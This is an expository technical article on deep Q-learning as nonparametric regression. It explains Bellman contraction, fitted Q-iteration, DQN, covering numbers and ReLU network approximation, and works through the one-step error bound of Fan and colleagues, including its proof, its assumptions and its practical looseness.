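# Deep Q-learning as nonparametric regression: what covering-number bounds prove and what they leave unexplained

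## Background: Q-functions, least-squares regression and covering numbers

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent, such as a game-playing program, can learn to act well from the rewards that follow its actions. In deep Q-learning, one family of reinforcement learning methods, a neural network estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The method became widely known in 2015, when Google DeepMind used it to train a program to play Atari video games. Theorists have since tried to explain when the network's estimates are accurate. Much of their work uses ideas from nonparametric regression, the branch of statistics that recovers an unknown function from noisy observations without assuming a formula for it. Nonparametric regression is relevant because deep Q-learning trains its network on a long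 series of prediction problems, each of which closely resembles an ordinary regression.

### Markov decision processes and the Q-function

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. At each time step the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state S′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that states are points in an r-dimensional unit cube, that there are finitely many actions, and that rewards never exceed R_max in absolute value. In pole balancing, for example, the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity, so r = 2, and the actions are pushing left, pushing right and not pushing.

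A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is usually judged by the discounted sum of the future rewards it produces, in which a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-function of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value, no Q-function can exceed V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. With γ = 0.99, V_max is 100 times R_max.

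Q* denotes the Q-function of the best policy. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally without planning, by choosing the action with the largest Q* value in each state. The problem of acting well therefore reduces to estimating one function of state and action.

That function satisfies a consistency condition. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action at the next state. The Bellman operator T applies the same recipe to any function Q, right or wrong:

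(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E( max over a′ of Q(S′, a′) )

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward, and E is the expectation over the random next state S′. Q* is the only bounded function that T leaves unchanged.

What makes T useful is that it brings functions closer together. Take two functions Q and G, and let ‖Q − G‖∞ stand for their sup-norm distance, the largest gap between them at any state and action. Apply T to both and subtract. The reward terms cancel, which leaves γ times the expected difference between two maxima. Two maxima never differ by more than the largest gap between the functions themselves, and therefore

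‖TQ − TG‖∞ ≤ γ · ‖Q − G‖∞

Such a map is called a contraction. Setting G = Q* shows that applying T to any function multiplies its distance to Q* by at most γ. Value iteration applies T repeatedly, computing Q₁ = TQ₀, Q₂ = TQ₁ and so on. After K rounds, the error is at most γ^K times the initial error.

For example, suppose a process has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 10 and 9. Starting from zero, value iteration gives (1, 0), then (1.9, 0.9), then (2.71, 1.71), and the largest error falls from 10 to 9, then 8.1, then 7.29. The better action already has the higher estimate after the first round, although both estimates are far too low. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99.

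A learning agent usually cannot use value iteration, which requires known transition probabilities to compute the expectation and few enough states to keep a table with one entry for each state and action.

### Fitted Q-iteration and deep Q-networks

Q-learning, which dates from 1989, removes the first requirement. After each observed transition, the algorithm moves the table entry for (s, a) slightly towards the observed reward plus γ times the largest entry at the next state. For finite tables this converges to Q* under mild conditions, provided that the agent keeps visiting every pair. Replacing the table with a neural network removes the second requirement. However, Riedmiller (2005) reports from experience in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration* that adjusting the weights to correct the estimate at one state-action pair changes the estimates elsewhere unpredictably. He considered this the main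 reason why such training was unreliable and typically took tens of thousands of episodes.

His remedy built on fitted Q-iteration, which Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) had named in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. The method uses a stored set of n transitions, each consisting of a state S_i, an action A_i, a reward R_i and a next state S_i′.

1. Start with Q₀ equal to zero everywhere.
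2. For every transition, compute the target Y_i = R_i + γ · max over a of Q_k(S_i′, a).
3. Fit a function to the targets by regression, with the pairs (S_i, A_i) as inputs. The result is Q_{k+1}.
4. Return to step 2 until K regressions are complete, then act greedily on the last fit.

The first regression estimates the expected immediate reward, since Q₀ is zero. The second estimates the best return over two steps, and each later one adds a step. When transitions are random, each target is a noisy estimate of the Bellman update, but its mean equals the update, and least-squares regression estimates that mean.

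Step 3 can use any regression method. Ernst and colleagues mostly used ensembles of decision trees, and proved that the sequence of fits converges if every prediction is a weighted average of the targets, with the same weights in every round. Nearest-neighbour methods meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not, so a theory of the neural version has to bound the error after K rounds without assuming that the fits converge.

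Riedmiller used a small network in step 3, with three inputs and two hidden layers of five units, and retrained it on all stored transitions in each round. On the pole-balancing task, he collected data from episodes of random pushes. In 23 of 50 repetitions, 50 episodes (about 300 transitions) were enough to produce a controller that passed every test. With 200 episodes (about 1,200 transitions), all 50 repetitions succeeded. The network had 45 connection weights, far fewer than the number of transitions. In a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, he used the current network to choose actions and added the new transitions to the stored data.

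The deep Q-network (DQN) used the same ingredients at a far larger scale. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) summarise the results they obtained with colleagues at Google DeepMind. The program received only the screen pixels, the score and the list of available actions, and it used one network design and one set of tuning parameters for all 49 Atari games. It outperformed earlier machine-learning methods in 43 games and scored above 75% of a professional human player's level in more than half.

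DQN learns while it plays. It mostly takes the action with the highest value estimated by its network, occasionally takes a random action to explore, and saves each transition in a replay buffer that holds up to a million transitions. For each update, it draws a small random batch from the buffer, computes targets as in step 2 above, and takes one gradient step on the network's weights to reduce the average squared difference between predictions and targets. The targets come from a second copy of the network, called the target network. Its weights stay frozen for a fixed number of steps, and then the algorithm replaces them with the current weights.

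Experience replay and the target network both address instability. Consecutive moments of a game look almost alike, so replay draws training samples at random from a large buffer to break up the dependence between them. Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off. The target network stops the targets from shifting with every weight update, so the Q-network fits fixed values between synchronisations.

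DQN is close enough to fitted Q-iteration that theorists study the older algorithm in its place. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the variant of fitted Q-iteration that evaluates a given policy as the "prototype or theoretical version" of many popular methods, citing DQN as an example. However, Fan and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure than DQN. They assume that the algorithm solves each regression exactly and draws n fresh, independent transitions for every round, whereas DQN takes a limited number of gradient steps between synchronisations and keeps drawing on the same buffer.

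### Nonparametric regression

How well fitted Q-iteration works depends on how well each regression works, and statisticians have studied that question for decades. In the basic model there are n independent observations

Y_i = f₀(X_i) + noise

where f₀ is an unknown function and the noise averages to zero at every input. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, takes the noise to be normally distributed and independent of the inputs. The least-squares estimate is the function f, out of some chosen class, that minimises the average of (Y_i − f(X_i))² over the sample.

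The reason for squaring becomes clear from a new observation (X, Y). Its expected squared gap splits into two parts:

E(Y − f(X))² = E(f₀(X) − f(X))² + variance of the noise

The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero. The noise variance is the same for every f, so with unlimited data the minimiser would be f₀. With limited data we have to restrict the class of functions, because a sufficiently flexible function can pass through every observed point and still be far from f₀ between them.

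Regression over a restricted class has two kinds of error. Suppose that f₀(x) = x² with x uniform between 0 and 1, that the noise has variance 1, and that the class contains only the lines θx with |θ| at most 1. The best line has θ = 3/4, and its mean squared distance from x² is 1/80. This is the squared approximation error, and more data does not reduce it. Estimating θ from n samples adds an estimation error of about 1/n, which equals the approximation error at n = 80. Allowing functions of the form θ₁x + θ₂x² removes the approximation error but roughly doubles the estimation error, to 2/n, so this richer class has the smaller total error once n exceeds about 80.

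When the formula for f₀ is unknown, one usually assumes that the function has some degree of smoothness, measured by the Hölder exponent β. For 0 < β ≤ 1, Hölder smoothness means that |f(x) − f(y)| is at most a constant times |x − y|^β. The case β = 1 is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep the function can be but allows kinks. For β > 1, let k be the largest integer strictly below β. The function must then have bounded derivatives up to order k, and its derivatives of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent β − k. For example, a function with β = 2.5 has bounded first and second derivatives, and its second derivative changes between two points by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between them.

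Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, determined how fast any method can learn such a function. For a β-smooth function of r variables, the best possible rate for the mean squared error is

n^(−2β/(2β + r))

The amount of data needed rises steeply with r, the number of variables. With β = 1, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data when r = 1, 8 times as much when r = 4, and 2,048 times as much when r = 20. Greater smoothness can compensate, but with r = 20, β must be 10 for a fourfold increase in data to halve the squared error. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that even the huge samples common in deep learning are far too small to offset these slow rates, and that networks must be benefiting from some structure in f₀ besides smoothness.

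Stone also studied the largest error over all inputs, or sup-norm error, for which the optimal rate is slower only by a logarithmic factor. The difference between largest and average error matters for Q-learning because the Bellman operator contracts in the sup-norm, while least squares controls an average over the inputs in the sample.

### Covering numbers

The estimation error depends on how many substantially different functions the class contains. Suppose first that the class is finite, with N members. For any single function, the average loss on the sample may be too low by chance, but the probability of a large discrepancy falls exponentially as n grows. The probability that this happens to at least one of the N functions is at most N times as large. Jiang and Xie recall the standard bound of this kind for classification errors. With n = 1,000 observations and 95% confidence, the gap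 between the observed and the true error rate is at most 0.043 for one candidate, 0.064 for all of 100 candidates at once, and 0.080 for all of 10,000. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm. For least squares, sharper arguments give an estimation error of order (log N)/n on the squared scale.

Even the lines θx form an infinite class, but lines with almost the same slope make almost the same predictions. A finite list of functions is a δ-cover of a class if every member of the class is within δ of some function on the list. The covering number N_δ is the length of the shortest such list, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. *Random Process and Metric Entropy* (Chen and Wang, 2022) gives the definition for any set with a distance, and the covering number depends on which distance is chosen. The bounds on Q-learning use the sup-norm, under which two functions are close only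 if they are close at every input. Replacing a function with the closest one on the list therefore changes each prediction by at most δ, both on the sample and on new data.

For the lines θx on the unit interval, the largest gap between θx and θ′x is |θ − θ′|, at x = 1. Covering the functions is therefore the same as covering the slopes from −1 to 1. Each chosen slope covers an interval of length 2δ, so about 1/δ slopes suffice. At δ = 0.01, the slopes −0.99, −0.97, …, 0.99 give a cover of 100 functions and a metric entropy of log 100, or about 4.6.

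With p parameters instead of one, the covering number multiplies across dimensions, so the metric entropy is about p · log(1/δ). Chen and Wang show that for a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions, measured in Euclidean distance, the entropy lies between p · log(1/δ) and p · log(2/δ + 1), or between 46 and 53 when p = 10 and δ = 0.01. The count carries over from parameters to functions as long as a small change in the parameters causes a proportionately small change in the output. A tenfold increase in precision then adds only about 2.3p to the entropy.

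Classes without a fixed number of parameters behave very differently. One example is the class of all functions on the unit interval that start at 0 and have slope at most 1 in absolute value. To cover this class, we can place grid points at spacing δ and round each function's value at those points to the nearest multiple of δ. Between neighboring grid points the rounded value goes up one step, goes down one step or stays the same, so there are at most 3^(1/δ) patterns. Two functions with the same pattern are never more than 2δ apart. No scheme could do much better, because there are 2^(1/δ) zigzag functions that rise or fall at full slope in each cell, and any two of them differ by at least 2δ somewhere. So the entropy grows like 1/δ. In r dimensions the grid has about δ^(−r) cells, and the entropy grows at that rate.

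| Class of functions | Growth of metric entropy | Rough size at δ = 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lines θx | log(1/δ) | 4.6 |
| 10 parameters | 10 · log(1/δ) | 46 |
| Lipschitz, r = 1 | 1/δ | 100 |
| Lipschitz, r = 4 | δ^(−4) | 100,000,000 |

These figures give Stone's rate. A finer cover represents f₀ more accurately, with squared error of about δ², but it contains more functions, which raises the estimation error to about δ^(−r)/n. The two errors are equal when δ = n^(−1/(2 + r)), and the squared error is then n^(−2/(2 + r)), which is Stone's formula for β = 1. For smoother functions the entropy grows only like δ^(−r/β), and the same balance gives the general rate. This argument is heuristic, but it shows why a covering number can determine a rate of convergence.

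### ReLU networks

The function classes in deep Q-learning are neural networks, and most of the theory concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU is the function σ(u) = max(u, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of shifts, applies σ to every entry, and repeats this with new weights and shifts for each hidden layer. A final matrix multiplication produces the output. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, and the width of a layer is its number of units.

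The output of such a network is piecewise linear in the input. The absolute value |x| equals σ(x) + σ(−x), which takes one hidden layer of width 2. Subtracting 1/2 and taking the absolute value again requires a second layer and produces a W-shaped function with four linear pieces. Subtracting 1/4 and taking the absolute value once more gives eight. A network with L layers of width 2 can therefore have 2^L pieces, while its number of weights grows only in proportion to L. Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep ReLU networks can come close to the optimal rate for any smoothness β, even though piecewise linear methods normally stop benefiting from additional smoothness once β exceeds 2.

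Besides depth and width, the theory tracks s, the number of nonzero weights and shifts. This can be as large as the total number of weights and shifts in a fully connected network, but is much smaller in a sparse one. Schmidt-Hieber found that s, rather than the total, acts as the model's effective dimension. He also requires every weight to lie between −1 and 1, which is consistent with the modest weights that training tends to produce. Fan and colleagues adopt the same class for Q-functions. They use one network per action, each taking the r coordinates of the state as input, and cap the outputs at V_max because no true Q-function exceeds it.

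## One Bellman update as a least-squares regression

Fitted Q-iteration solves K regressions in a row, so bounding its final error starts with bounding the error of one regression. Each regression holds the current function Q fixed and fits a function Q̂ to n targets computed from Q. Value iteration would replace Q with exactly TQ. The one-step error is the root-mean-square distance between Q̂ and TQ, and Fan and colleagues bound it by treating the fit as an ordinary regression problem.

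### The target as a noisy observation

Let X = (S, A) be a state-action pair that comes from a fixed sampling distribution. Once the algorithm has observed the reward R and the next state S′, it computes the target

Y = R + γ · max over a of Q(S′, a)

Now hold X fixed and average Y over the possible rewards and next states. By the definition of the Bellman operator, the result is TQ at X:

E(Y | X) = TQ(X)

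We can therefore write Y = TQ(X) + ξ, where ξ is noise in the target that averages to zero at every state-action pair. This is the standard regression model, with TQ as the unknown function f₀.

For example, suppose an action earns no reward and leads with probability 0.3 to a state where the largest value of Q is 10, and otherwise to a state where the largest value is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 9 in 30% of transitions and 0 in the rest. Its mean, 2.7, is TQ at that state-action pair, and the noise is either +6.3 or −2.7. Least squares estimates this mean even though no single target is close to it.

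The identity depends on the maximum in TQ being inside the expectation, so that a single observed next state gives an unbiased target. Some methods estimate state values instead of state-action values, and their Bellman operator averages the outcome of each action before taking the maximum over actions. With a single sample per action, their targets would be too high on average, because the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true mean.

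The noise is bounded. Rewards never exceed R_max and Q never exceeds V_max, so the target is at most R_max + γ · V_max, which equals V_max. The same limit holds for TQ, so |ξ| is at most 2V_max. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, set out the same reduction and conclude from this bound that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that large values are no more likely than under some normal distribution. The noise in a Bellman target varies in size across state-action pairs, unlike the noise in Schmidt-Hieber's model, but the proof needs only the bound. The noise is zero where the reward and the next state are certain, and large where chance decides between a good and a bad next state.

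### What the target network does for the regression

Besides keeping the targets still, a target network has a statistical benefit, which Fan and colleagues point out. Consider a program without a target network, in which the same weights θ produce both the prediction and the target. Write ‖f‖ for the root-mean-square size of a function f under the sampling distribution. The expected squared gap between prediction and target again splits into two parts:

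expected loss = ‖Q_θ − TQ_θ‖² + E[ variance of R + γ · max over a of Q_θ(S′, a), given X ]

The program should reduce the mean-squared Bellman error, ‖Q_θ − TQ_θ‖². But the variance also depends on θ, so minimising the sum of the two favours weights that give similar values to all possible next states, even if their true values are very different.

A process with three states and one action shows the size of the effect. From state s, the process moves to u or v with equal probability and without reward. From u it collects a reward of 1 and stops, and from v it stops without reward. With γ = 0.9, the true values of s, u and v are 0.45, 1 and 0. A table with three free entries can hold these values exactly, but if all three states are equally common in the data, the entries that minimise the expected loss are 0.45, 0.86 and 0.14. They differ from the true values because the variance term adds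 a penalty of γ²/4 times the squared difference between the entries for u and v, which more data does not remove.

With a frozen function Q in the target, the decomposition becomes

expected loss = ‖Q_θ − TQ‖² + E[ variance of R + γ · max over a of Q(S′, a), given X ]

The variance no longer involves θ, so minimising the expected loss is the same as minimising the distance to TQ. If the network class contains TQ, the minimiser is TQ, and each synchronisation completes one exact step of value iteration. In the example, if Q starts at zero, the first regression gives 0, 1 and 0, and the second gives the true values.

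The argument applies to a program that minimises the loss with θ in both the prediction and the target. Most Q-learning programs without a target network treat the target as a constant when they compute each gradient, then recompute it after the step. The expected step then moves Q_θ towards TQ_θ and contains no variance term, so these programs do not have this bias. For them, the benefit of a target network is that they can finish one regression before starting the next.

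### The one-step theorem

The theorem concerns a class of functions that never exceed V_max in absolute value. Let N_δ be the covering number of this class in the sup-norm, let Q be any function in the class, and let Q̂ be the exact least-squares fit to n targets computed from Q. Fan and colleagues show that for every δ > 0 and every ε between 0 and 1,

E‖Q̂ − TQ‖² ≤ (1 + ε)² · ω + C · V_max² · log N_δ / (n · ε) + C′ · V_max · δ

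The expectation on the left averages over samples of n transitions, and the constants C and C′ do not depend on n, the function class or the decision process.

For each function g in the class, the squared approximation error is the squared distance between Tg and the member of the class closest to it. The quantity ω is the largest of these errors. The proof produces only the error for the Q that supplied the targets. Fan and colleagues use the worst case because Q comes from an earlier fit, and nobody can say in advance which function it will be.

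The term with log N_δ is the estimation error. The last term comes from replacing the class with a finite list, and a finer list makes it as small as we like. A finer list adds little to the metric entropy of a class with a fixed number of weights, so the usual choice is δ = 1/n. The parameter ε appears only in the analysis, not in the algorithm. Setting ε = 1 gives the form that later arguments use, which is four times the squared approximation error plus a constant times V_max² · log N_δ / n. A smaller ε brings the factor 4 closer to 1 but increases the estimation error.

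### How much noise the network can fit

The proof must show that a function fitted to n noisy targets is also close to their conditional mean, both on the sample and elsewhere. Here ‖f‖_n denotes the root mean square of f over the n sampled pairs.

Since Q̂ minimises the squared loss on the sample, its loss is no larger than that of any other function f in the class. Substitute TQ(X_i) + ξ_i for each target Y_i and expand the squares. The terms ξ_i² appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

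‖Q̂ − TQ‖_n² ≤ ‖f − TQ‖_n² + (2/n) · Σ ξ_i · (Q̂(X_i) − f(X_i))

If f is the member of the class closest to TQ, the first term on the right is, on average over samples, the squared approximation error. The sum measures how much the fitted function Q̂ follows the noise, so a bound on it limits overfitting. If Q̂ did not depend on the sample, the sum would average to zero, because the noise averages to zero at every input. But the algorithm fits Q̂ to the noisy targets, and a function from a very flexible class could match the noise exactly.

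The next step replaces Q̂ with f_k, the function nearest to it in the δ-cover f₁, …, f_N, where N = N_δ. Since f_k differs from Q̂ by at most δ at every input and |ξ_i| is at most 2V_max, the replacement changes the noise term by at most 4V_max · δ. The index k still depends on the sample, but it can take only N_δ values, so it is enough to bound the noise term for all the functions in the cover at once.

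For a single function f_j, fixed in advance, the average of ξ_i · (f_j(X_i) − TQ(X_i)) is a weighted sum of independent, bounded terms with mean zero. Given the inputs, its standard deviation is at most

V_max · ‖f_j − TQ‖_n / √n

and the probability that it exceeds t times this amount is at most 2 · exp(−t²/2). With N_δ functions, the probability that at least one of them exceeds its limit is at most N_δ times as large. The product stays small once t is a little above √(2 · log N_δ). For a cover of 10,000 functions, that is about 4.3 standard deviations, compared with about 2 for a single function at 95% confidence. So for all cover elements together, the noise term is at most of order

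V_max · ‖f_j − TQ‖_n · √(log N_δ / n)

The factor ‖f_j − TQ‖_n decides the rate. A hasty argument would replace it with its largest possible value, 2V_max, and arrive at an error bound of order V_max² · √(log N_δ / n). But f_k is within δ of Q̂, so the factor is, up to δ, the very error that we want to bound. Let a² be the expected value of ‖Q̂ − TQ‖_n². Collecting the pieces gives an inequality in which a appears on both sides:

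a² ≤ 2ab + c

Here b is a constant times V_max · √(log N_δ / n), and c is the squared approximation error plus a constant times V_max · δ. Since 2ab is never more than a²/2 + 2b², we can subtract a²/2 from both sides and double the result:

a² ≤ 4b² + 2c

The estimation error is now 4b², which is of order V_max² · log N_δ / n. It is this small because a function close to TQ can fit only a little of the noise. The hasty argument gives the square root of log N_δ / n instead. When log N_δ / n is 0.0001, its square root is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger. Splitting 2ab in other proportions reduces the factor in front of c from 2 to 1 + ε.

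### From the sample to new state-action pairs

So far the bound applies only to the sampled pairs. The fit could still be wrong between them, even if rewards and transitions are deterministic and the targets contain no noise. The same argument, applied again, compares the sample average of (f_j − TQ)² with its average under the sampling distribution.

The tool here is Bernstein's inequality. Take n independent terms with mean zero, none larger than M in absolute value and each with variance at most v. The probability that their average exceeds t in absolute value is at most

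2 · exp( −n · t² / (2v + 2Mt/3) )

Unlike bounds that use only M, this one improves when the variance is small. The squared gap (f_j − TQ)² is at most 4V_max², and its variance is at most 4V_max² · ‖f_j − TQ‖², since a fourth power is at most the largest square times the square. The fluctuations are therefore small for cover elements that are close to TQ. Applying the inequality to each element, and multiplying the probability by N_δ as before, shows that for every element the two averages differ by at most about

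3 · V_max · ‖f_j − TQ‖ · √(log N_δ / n) + 3 · V_max² · log N_δ / n

For the cover element nearest to Q̂, the unknown error appears again as a factor, so the step from a² ≤ 2ab + c works as it did for the noise. Using this step twice produces the square in (1 + ε)². Integrating the tail probabilities turns these high-probability bounds into a bound on the expectation. The argument assumes that log N_δ is at most n. If log N_δ is larger, the theorem is trivially true because the squared error is at most 4V_max².

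Fan and colleagues' published proof has a gap at this point. They divide the fluctuations of all cover elements by a single scale, which is at least the distance from TQ to the farthest element. They then bound that scale by the distance from TQ to the fitted network. This inequality generally fails because a cover of a rich class contains many functions that are far from TQ. Schmidt-Hieber's proof of the corresponding lemma for ordinary regression uses a separate scale for each element, as in the argument above. With that change, the theorem holds as stated.

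### Why the cover uses the sup-norm

The proof replaces Q̂ with a nearby element of the cover in two averages, one over the sample and one over the sampling distribution. Functions that are close in the sup-norm are close at every input, so the same cover works for both averages and for every possible sample.

A cover in the root-mean-square norm ‖·‖ would be smaller, but the theorem would be false with it. A counterexample is a class that contains TQ and every function that is zero except for n extremely narrow spikes. The spiky functions are almost zero in this norm, so a single element of the cover is enough for all of them. But least squares can fit every target exactly by putting one spike on each sampled pair, and the distance from that fit to TQ is still about ‖TQ‖. In the sup-norm, the spiky functions are far apart, so the class has a large covering number, as it should. Measuring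 distance only at the sampled pairs would also separate them, but that cover would change with every sample and would not measure how functions differ at other inputs.

The steeper the functions can be, the larger a sup-norm cover must be. For example, take ramps on the unit interval that are 0 up to a point θ, rise with slope B, and then stay at 1. Two ReLUs can produce such a ramp. Moving θ by a distance h changes the function by B · h at some input, until the change reaches its maximum of 1. A sup-norm cover therefore needs about B/(2δ) ramps, which for δ = 0.01 means 50,000 when B = 1,000 and 50 million when B is a million. In the root-mean-square norm with uniformly distributed inputs, about 5,000 ramps are enough, however steep they are. The theorem uses the natural logarithms of these counts, which are 10.8 and 17.7 for the two sup-norm covers and 8.5 for the root-mean-square cover,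 so the difference is mild as long as the slope has a limit. Without a limit, no finite list covers the class in the sup-norm, because two vertical steps at different places always differ by 1 somewhere.

This explains why Fan and colleagues, like Schmidt-Hieber, require every network weight to lie between −1 and 1. Bounding the weights also bounds the network's slope, although that bound can be very large in a deep network. The slope's effect on N_δ should be considered together with the choice of depth and width.

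Regression bounds based on the VC-dimension can avoid limits on the weights. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) distinguishes these bounds from those based on covering numbers. The VC-dimension is a combinatorial measure of class size, roughly the largest number of points at which functions from the class can lie above or below given levels in every possible pattern. For the ramps it is small at any slope, because moving θ can produce only a few patterns. The proof is longer, because it has to control the covers for all possible samples instead of relying on one fixed list.

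### The bound in numbers

If the class has 1,000 free weights, δ = 1/n, and each weight contributes log(1/δ), the metric entropy is about 1,000 · log n. Fan and colleagues leave C unspecified, but Schmidt-Hieber's lemma has explicit constants. For functions with values between 0 and F, and ε = 1, his estimation error is about 72 · F² · log N_δ / n. Q-functions range from −V_max to V_max, so F corresponds to 2V_max. His constants assume normal noise with variance 1, so they indicate only the order of magnitude for Bellman targets.

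| Samples n | log N_δ | log N_δ / n | 72 · log N_δ / n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,210 | 0.92 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 11,513 | 0.115 | 8.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,816 | 0.014 | 0.99 |
| 10,000,000 | 16,118 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |

Ten times as much data reduces the value in the third column by a factor of more than eight. At a million samples, that value corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.12 · V_max before constants. This is still a large error, since with γ = 0.99 it is about 12 times the largest reward.

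With the constants included, the bound is much weaker. The squared error of a function with values between 0 and F cannot exceed F², so an entry above 1 in the last column carries no information. For 1,000 weights, the bound becomes informative only at about a million samples, and bringing the estimation error down to a root-mean-square error of 0.1 · F would take about 135 million. A real network of this size may need less data, because the proof allows for the worst function in the cover, the largest possible noise and an unfavourable sample all at once, and its constants were not optimised. The theorem shows how the error changes with n and the size of the class, but it is a poor guide to how many transitions a particular agent needs.

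### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the n transitions are independent draws from one distribution, both when it bounds the noise and when it applies Bernstein's inequality. Fan and colleagues defend this assumption as an idealisation of experience replay, arguing that with a large buffer and some random exploration, a random batch resembles independent draws from an exploratory policy. Halgryn and colleagues object that an agent produces its data sequentially, so even randomly chosen transitions remain dependent, and they derive slower rates for that case.

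The function Q must also be fixed before the algorithm draws the sample. If Q was fitted to the same transitions, it carries information about which next states occurred, and the identity E(Y | X) = TQ(X) fails. Drawing a fresh batch for each of the K rounds prevents this. Conditional on everything up to round k, the latest fit is a fixed function, so the theorem applies to round k + 1 with that function as Q. The K rounds use nK transitions in total. At γ = 0.99, value iteration needs 459 rounds to reduce its initial error by a factor of 100, which would take 459 million transitions if each regression used a million. The theorem does not cover DQN's repeated use of one buffer.

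Finally, Q̂ has to be the exact minimiser of the squared loss over the whole class. The proof uses this only in its opening inequality, so the bound is easy to adjust when training falls short. Schmidt-Hieber shows that if the average squared loss on the sample exceeds the global minimum by Δ in expectation, the upper bound grows by (1 + ε)² · Δ. He also proves that the expected squared error is at least (1 − ε)² · Δ, minus terms of about the same size as the estimation error. A large Δ therefore guarantees a large error, at least when the class is small enough for the estimation error to be small. Neither bound establishes whether gradient descent on a deep network reaches a small Δ.

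## How network size sets the convergence rate

In the one-step theorem, a larger network reduces the approximation error but increases the estimation error. To find the best size, Fan and colleagues use earlier results on how fast each error changes with s, the number of nonzero weights. A theorem by Schmidt-Hieber gives the number of weights a ReLU network needs to approximate a smooth function. A covering bound, which they credit to a textbook by Anthony and Bartlett, limits how many substantially different functions a network with s nonzero weights can produce.

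### Approximating a smooth function with ReLUs

Let f be a β-smooth function of r variables on the unit cube, and let K bound its derivatives. Schmidt-Hieber proves that for every sufficiently large integer N and every positive integer m, some ReLU network with weights between −1 and 1 stays within

K · 3^β · N^(−β/r) + (2K + 1) · (1 + r² + β²) · 6^r · N · 2^(−m)

of f at every input. The network has at most 141 · (r + β + 1)^(r+3) · N · (m + 6) nonzero weights, and its depth grows in proportion to m. Choosing m as a large enough multiple of log n makes the second term negligible. For fixed r and β, about N · log n weights therefore give an accuracy of order N^(−β/r).

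The exponent comes from Taylor's theorem. If about N grid points are spread evenly over the cube, neighbours are about N^(−1/r) apart. Around each grid point, a Taylor polynomial of degree below β approximates f with an error of order (distance)^β, which is N^(−β/r) at the next grid point. In two dimensions, for example, a 10 by 10 grid has a spacing of about 0.1, so the error is of order 0.01 when β = 2.

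To join the polynomials, the construction multiplies each one by a hat function, which equals 1 at its own grid point and falls to 0 at the neighbouring ones, and then adds the products. The hat functions add up to 1 everywhere, so the sum is a weighted average of the polynomials centred nearby, all of which are close to f.

All of this requires multiplication, which a ReLU network can only approximate. The construction starts by approximating the parabola x(1 − x) with a triangle of height 1/4 that peaks at x = 1/2. Adding two side-by-side triangles of height 1/16 improves the approximation, as does then adding four of height 1/64. After m steps, the sum equals x(1 − x) at every multiple of 2^(−m) and is linear in between, with a largest error of 4^(−(m+1)). Ten steps bring the error below one in four million. Each step takes one more layer, which computes the new triangles from the previous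 set. A network with a single hidden layer would need about a thousand units to produce the same 1,024 linear pieces.

Products follow from an identity. With g(x) = x(1 − x),

xy = g((x − y + 1)/2) − g((x + y)/2) + (x + y)/2 − 1/4

A small subnetwork can therefore multiply two numbers between 0 and 1 to within 2^(−m), and multiplying in pairs extends this to products of many factors. This is how depth lets piecewise linear functions exploit smoothness beyond β = 2. The network also has to scale up some very small intermediate values. Because its weights are limited, it does this by copying each value to many units and adding the copies, which needs no weight larger than 1.

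The theorem's constants are enormous. With r = 4 and β = 2, the factor in front of N · (m + 6) is about 116 million. The theorem also requires N to be at least (β + 1)^r, which is about 5 × 10^47 for β = 2 and r = 100. It describes how accuracy improves as networks grow, but when r is 100 it doesn't apply to any network that a computer could store. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, later derived error bounds with polynomial prefactors.

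### Rounding the weights to obtain a cover

The covering bound states that for networks with L hidden layers and s nonzero weights,

log N_δ ≤ (s + 1) · log( 2(L + 1) · D² / δ )

where D is the product, over all layers, of the width plus one. The proof rounds every weight to a grid and counts the networks that remain.

Suppose every weight and shift changes by at most h. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a unit in the first hidden layer, which adds r products and a shift, changes by at most (r + 1) · h. Its value is at most r + 1. A unit in the next layer sums the units below it with weights of at most 1, so it magnifies a change from below by at most the width of that layer, and the largest possible value grows by a factor of at most the width plus one. The ReLU never increases a difference. Changing one layer's weights therefore changes the output by at most h · D, and changing the weights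 in all L + 1 layers changes it by at most (L + 1) · D · h.

Rounding each weight to a grid of spacing δ/((L + 1)D) changes the output by at most δ. Each weight then has about 2(L + 1)D/δ possible values. Each nonzero weight can also occupy any of at most D positions, so it contributes at most 2(L + 1)D²/δ possibilities. Multiplying over s weights and taking the logarithm gives the bound. The extra 1 in s + 1 allows for networks with fewer than s nonzero weights.

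Schmidt-Hieber proves the bound in this form and calls the textbook theorem only a related result. His D includes the input layer. Fan and colleagues leave that layer out, which is harmless because it changes the logarithm by only 2 · log(r + 1), or 3.2 when r = 4.

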